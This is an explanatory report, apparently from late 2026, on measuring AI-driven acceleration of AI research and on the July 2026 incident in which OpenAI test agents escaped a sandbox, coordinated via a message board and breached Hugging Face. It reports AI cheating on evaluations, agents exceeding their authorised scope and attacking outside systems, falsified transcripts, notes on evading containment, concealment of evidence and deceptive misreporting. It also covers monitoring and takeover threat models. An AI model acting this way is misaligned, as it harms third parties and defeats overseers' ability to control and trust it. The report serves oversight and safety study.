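| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted success rate for Opus 4.5 |
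|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is shallow, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours still fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. A company that wanted to use a model's work without checking it would need a much higher success rate. Extending this curve to 99% gives a task length of about seven seconds, but that extrapolates far beyond the data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

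The success rate is also an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task therefore helps much less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

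A model with a five-hour horizon may not be able to do everything an experienced employee does in five hours. METR's contractors are new to the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. The tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole.

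The same proportional increase in task length may not represent the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extrapolate from a trend that includes this range may be counting some progress that was easy to make.

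### Where the tasks run out

METR's task set has few tasks longer than 16 hours. When a model solves most of the tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of the longest ones, or lies beyond all of them. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

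| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the top of the middle interval is more than five years of work. There are reasonable objections to all three ways of handling attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR needed most. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind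 Mythos.

METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, neither of which suggested that Sol was far ahead of other models. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that progress continues as before, and a threshold for self-improvement is meant to detect when it doesn't. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

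METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, and that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had detected and reported incidents. It thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught the model to hide its misbehaviour. Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

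METR extended its measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It also added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on those. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

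These results matter for the forecasts because research includes deciding what to study. Developers can train models by trial and reward when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Training them this way to choose a research direction is much harder, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

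### What the companies measure themselves

A developer can also look for acceleration in its own work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

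In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may overrate AI contributions. The index also doesn't measure Claude's share of progress, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people do the few that determine whether the next model is better.

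That month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but it is far from OpenAI's Critical level.

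| Measure | What would count | Latest result | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's twofold test | A year brings two years' progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the gain | Met in November 2026, on expectation | METR reviewed the acceleration up to October |
| Anthropic's automation index | Claude leads the work under human supervision | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models |
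| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks of a few days, under human direction | Claimed in September 2026 | OpenAI |

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's claims at first had little evidence to examine. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports that the model had automated any important field.

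Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that Anthropic was much further from the threshold. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

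METR reviewed that report as part of a wider 11-week investigation of acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and about 15 interviews. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. From all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it.

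An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true figure is above 2. The estimate also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much ability as one lower down, an assumption that failed for parts of Fithian's time-horizon data. The result covers well-specified tasks, on which models improve fastest. The choice of baseline also matters, because the policy requires comparison with both Anthropic's fastest earlier progress and an expected rate.

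METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for about 0.8 of the additional year by this estimate. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might explain how the acceleration began, but METR thought they could not explain why it had lasted.

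Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported much larger gains, rating themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes partly from informal Slack polls, and earlier METR research found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Even if the figure were accurate, overall progress might only have doubled. Suppose AI made the steps that take up 55% of a research project's time 12 times as fast and left the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The project would then take 45% plus about 5% of the original time, or about half.

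The investigation's main weakness is that outsiders can't retrace it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement about how to combine it. This is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and these were less comfortable for Anthropic than those in Anthropic's own August report.

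### Whether the acceleration will feed on itself

A company that doubles its pace once makes progress twice as fast, but its progress doesn't keep accelerating. For acceleration to be self-reinforcing, the gains from AI research have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR believed that the pace could increase further by default, although AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his, but didn't specify which.

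thezvi reads the results as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, whose reading of the report and the policy was that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the automation data has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly automating it by the end of that year. That forecast is fragile, because the index rose from almost nothing in six months and cannot go above 100%. Automating the first quarter of the work is also probably easier than automating the last.

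Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses information that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, he writes, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which automated research leads quickly to AI far beyond human ability. The group's leaders estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

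Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A 16-hour horizon has to double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That takes about 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, but 49 months if it doubles every seven. If Naam is right that horizons on real work are also starting from a lower level, reaching 2,000 hours would take even longer.

Naam's evidence is a strong objection to treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office, but it is a weaker reply to METR's investigation. Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, while METR studied only Anthropic and relied heavily on models nobody outside the company could use. If METR had used only released models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. A model can also speed up researchers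 without completing long tasks unaided, and METR found that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

The evidence for a substantial speed-up at Anthropic is good, though readers cannot verify all of it. The evidence that the speed-up will compound is much weaker. It is mainly that no bottlenecks are visible, and the poor results on judgement tasks suggest that judgement might be one. A few more months of data on real research would help settle the question, but Anthropic would be using better models during those months.

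### What the evidence led companies to do

Anthropic became less confident that it would notice acceleration in time. In its prospectus of 26 October 2026 for a planned public share sale, it warned that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, Zinner reports, it added that this had already occurred. When it declared the threshold met on 10 November, it did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

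Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this point to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats, including from people and AI systems inside the company. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are safe. The two conditional promises to delay, described earlier, apply only above this threshold, so they became relevant in November. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

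The clearest changes came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. In September he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow down so that work on risks could keep up. At the end of November he announced voluntary measures and proposed legal limits on self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others. Amodei presented the delay to the next model's training as one of the voluntary measures and said no incident had caused it.

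It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the measurements. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month to improve protection against theft of the model's weights. The disclosure came before METR's report and before Anthropic declared the threshold met, though Anthropic already had much of the underlying data. Outsiders could not confirm the length of the delay because none of them had seen the original schedule.

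Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the period far too short. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every six weeks, the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research for a third of the time. But researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the new model's improvement over it. The wait may be more useful because it leaves two weeks to test a model before it helps build its successor, provided the tests take no longer than that. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation alone.

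## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the warnings before it

Testing a model before anyone relies on it protects people only if the test itself is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act through software tools) got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers had discussed this kind of danger for years, mostly as a hypothetical. But in the two months before the breach, OpenAI's agents had already done several of the same things, and some OpenAI staff had noticed.

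### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August attributes most of the activity to a research model, never meant for release, that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

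OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. One agent coordinated others by giving them hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

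Impossible tasks seem to have led to the attack. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got those answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get around this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. Agents joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

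Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response, so the evidence of what OpenAI knew before the breach comes mostly from OpenAI.

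### What OpenAI had already seen

On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that required online files, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and began leaving their own. On 26 May, agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed around that time, but OpenAI's report does not describe any response.

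On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the package service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaws it had found and told the software's developer. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

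By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, exchange messages and take over internal software. They treated the takeover as a security fault and repaired it. The repair was necessary, but it didn't address the agents' tendency to look for another fault, and the agents soon found one. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the message board was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

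The most useful warning was probably in training records that nobody had analysed. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use, and unauthorised data sharing between agents rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software accessed the hidden original, copied it and received credit for the answer. A developer that had tracked these trends could have seen the problem growing before it started the July tests.

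There may have been other warning signs. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post, relays a Reuters report that an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. One of Reuters' anonymous sources also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. It isn't clear whether these events were separate from those in OpenAI's report.

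### What outsiders had already published

Outside evaluators had been reporting for months that agents cheated. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) reported that agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour it analysed involved deception. OpenAI knew before the breach how often Sol had cheated in METR's June evaluation, because it had reviewed METR's post.

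The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It published this finding on 21 July, too late to warn of the Hugging Face breach, but it had published related work earlier. In March it released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. In April it described a sandboxed agent that had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's countermeasures.

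Evaluators reasonably treated cheating as a measurement problem, because it makes a model's time horizon hard to estimate. But cheating is also evidence of how a model behaves. An agent that searches for hidden answers has already stopped doing the task it was given, and the same behavior becomes dangerous when the answers are on someone else's computer.

The individual behaviours were well known, but none of this published work predicted that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves. Only OpenAI knew of such cooperation, because its staff had watched an early version of it in May and June. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

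### How long detection and disclosure took

Tests at organisations besides OpenAI also reached real targets in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the earliest of Anthropic's cases dated to April. The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, and another OpenAI agent reached the internet in September.

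| Incident in 2026 | Occurred | Noticed by the organisation running the model | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet in training | 26 May | Around the same time | Early August |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
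| UK AI Security Institute cyber test | On or before 28 July | 28 July or later | By late September |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet in training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September |

Hugging Face discovered the July breach before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

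OpenAI found the connection only because agents then attacked OpenAI itself. An alert on 19 July led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI recognised its own agents' work nine days after the breach began and 55 days after agents first reached the internet.

This delay arose mainly because the people who saw the evidence didn't recognise what it meant, or didn't get it to someone who could stop the tests. Better detection tools would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI's tool raised its June alert within about a day of agents taking administrator control, and a person investigated.

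In Anthropic's case, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the public announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic later searched its test transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A company can't rely on people to notice a breach by reading that many transcripts.

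The institute's incident is more discouraging in one respect, because its staff had spent months studying this behaviour. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's finding that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two. The institute had published its sandbox benchmark four months earlier, but on 1 October it was still describing security changes to its own tests and remaining work.

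The public learned of most of these events when the organisations chose to disclose them. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. California's SB 53 probably didn't require the breach to be reported as a loss of control either, because nobody was killed or injured.

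### Why capability thresholds did not catch it

OpenAI had already rated Sol High in cybersecurity, but that rating required safeguards only before release and before large-scale internal use. The research model was never meant for release, and only a few people at OpenAI used it. Only models rated Critical required safeguards during development, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. A company can follow such rules and still supervise a dangerous model weakly while testing it. In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model, but that Astra was not involved in the breach.

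Capability tests also create risk, because testers remove a model's safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time. OpenAI found that agents given more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. Testing under these conditions makes a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability more trustworthy, but it also makes strong containment more necessary.

In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on major training runs, which it considered the highest risk, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

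A capability threshold also doesn't measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI's tests measured whether agents could carry out an attack, but nobody was measuring how often they would attack something outside the test. Testing the version that customers use wouldn't have helped much. In preliminary experiments after the breach, the instructions and software around OpenAI's commercial coding product cut agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. An evaluator who tested only that version would therefore need roughly a hundred times as many runs to see the behaviour as often.

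Tests of single agents can also miss problems that arise in groups. In an invented example, each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board that others will join. An evaluator who runs 300 separate agents has about a 3% chance of seeing one do so. A company that runs 20,000 agents on a shared service has an 86% chance, and one board is enough to draw in hundreds of agents that would never have started one themselves. The earlier calculation for failed tests doesn't apply because attempts stop being independent once agents can communicate.

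Experience with Claude Mythos Preview had pointed to the same gap. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wider internal use, but acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while it was monitoring the model's use inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before deployment are necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and renewing their authorisation regularly.

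The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the same problem in October 2026. It had become known for testing finished models but was now also concerned with how companies build them, because in its view risks now emerge during development and not only at release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, set out the challenges AISI saw emerging for developers and the technical practices it considered most urgent. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack during AISI's own July test.

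### Whether the new monitoring would have worked

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. This is weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI built it after studying this one, when its engineers knew what the agents had done and how they had described it in their reasoning. A different model might escape in a way nobody has thought to look for.

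The replay also tested only whether an alert would sound, and OpenAI had already let a test continue after a correct alert in June. Under its new, stricter rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Whether they can follow that rule depends on the number of false alarms. Küsters warns that detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of records. If a company ran two million agents a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would get 200 false alarms a day, or about one every seven minutes, and would be under constant pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

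Monitoring also depends on honest records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. It also found little sign that agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Both statements are reassuring about July, but later models could be better at hiding what they do.

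The September incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody had designed the system around it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. That is a great improvement on July, but it is only one success, and the company can't count escapes that its monitors missed. The agent had also reached the internet before anyone could respond.

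### Misconfigured tests or a rehearsal for worse

OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It stresses that the models lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for its four incidents. An outside partner had built all of the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let it reach real systems.

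This explanation fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. A model that has been told its targets are simulated may attack a real company without any sign that it has exceeded its instructions, but OpenAI's agents recognised that they were exceeding theirs. The conditions behind the breach were also less rare than OpenAI's wording suggests, since 22% of the ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any model and the company admits that it can't guarantee every training task is solvable as intended.

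The institute's simulations are a useful check because they remove the configuration error. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Correct configuration can stop such attacks from reaching real systems, but the models still attempted them in these tests.

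Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, drew a much darker lesson in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, speaking only for himself. According to the introduction to the published lectures, he thinks the breach followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He said that the risk of a takeover within three years was high and that developers should probably slow down now. He also said that no quantitative model supports any particular probability.

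The breach is good evidence for part of this argument. The agents divided up work, shared stolen credentials and tried to alter the records they thought would be used to judge them. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which goes beyond an agent cheating for its own score. But the two missing elements would turn a break-in into a takeover, and the breach provides little evidence of how likely they are to appear. Everything the agents did served the narrow goal of passing a test. It is worrying enough that such a goal led them into another company's production systems, and preventing a repeat doesn't require agreement on how likely a takeover is.

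The breach also strengthens the case for more imaginative foresight. Analysts usually build a threat model around one attacker or one model, but here the danger came from many copies that were supposed to be separate. Planners could have used what was already known to ask what would happen if persistent agents with impossible tasks found each other. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, because they could have imagined many other combinations that never occurred. It takes less effort to assume containment has already failed, then check who would notice and whether they have the authority to stop the test. OpenAI's handling of the June alert would have been a poor result in such an exercise.

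Investigators can also learn more from each incident to help predict the next. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training that encouraged it, and to judge whether a company's remedies address that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though it thinks a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The investigation of the July attack covered the agents' behaviour in detail, but its scope did not include the training incidents in May, where the message board began.

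## Requiring evidence of safety before training or release continues

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of how the model behaved in internal tests. OpenAI's earlier decisions, such as rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, had depended mainly on what a model could do. Showing that a model behaves well is harder than showing that it has a dangerous ability, because testers need to see the ability only once but have to establish that bad behaviour almost never happens.

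### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, according to the newspaper's account, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

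Jain described a loose standard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Press accounts of the decision include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell, or whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

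GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. For example, a coding agent that needs a file it has no permission to open may seem lazy if it stops to ask, but it exceeds its authority if it finds another way in. Training that rewards finished tasks pushes a model towards finding another way in, and OpenAI's agents had far exceeded their authority when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

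OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. It also planned to build later GPT-6 models from the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Reusing the base model would avoid the expense of training a new one. On 18 November OpenAI still described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back.

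Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the decision to the normal course of business. That explanation has some merit, because few customers want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The case is good evidence that behavioural tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if a badly behaved model were also far ahead of its competitors'.

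The decision also showed that a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next. On 1 September OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best did what people intended. Four weeks later it judged that the next version had regressed. Developers can often estimate a model's abilities from its predecessor's, because abilities usually improve. But behaviour can get worse, so developers have to test it again with each version.

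### Moving the burden of proof

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let training continue by default until a model reached a capability threshold, at which point it required extra safeguards. But in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By late September OpenAI wanted to make this the general rule, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

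The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company will accept a model that takes an unauthorised action in no more than 1% of tasks, and it sees one violation in 100 independent tests. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the result doesn't establish whether the rate is above or below 1%. The company continues if its rule is to restrict a model when danger is shown, but waits if its rule is to continue only when safety is shown. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need something like the 299 clean tests in the first section's table.

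Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 already put part of the burden of proof on the developer. The company had to show that the model lacked a dangerous ability, and when it couldn't, it added safeguards and released the model. OpenAI's rule applies earlier and requires a developer to stop training if it can't show that continuing is safe.

### A safety case, step by step

Ideally, the documentation OpenAI envisions would become a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this kind of structured argument to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that frontier developers use safety cases for decisions about training as well as release, two years before OpenAI's guidelines.

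A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be shown false. The developer then argues for the claim by breaking it into parts and giving evidence for each. Someone else tries to rebut the case, and the developer has to answer the objections, weaken the claim or give up the plan. In the following invented example, a company wants to train a coding model for four weeks.

| Part of the case | Example |
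|---|---|
| Claim | No agent in this training run will damage a system outside the company |
| Argument | Agents can't reach the internet, and if one does, staff will stop it before it does damage |
| Evidence | Test attackers escaped in 1 of 100 attempts; staff stopped 96 of 100 staged escapes in time |
| Rebuttal | An agent that escapes might use the same flaw to disable the monitoring |

If the two barriers fail independently, the chance that an attempted escape leads to damage is 1% × 4%, or one in 2,500. If a single flaw defeats both barriers, as the rebuttal suggests, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Even at the lower figure, the chance of at least one damaging escape in 1,000 serious attempts would be about 33%.

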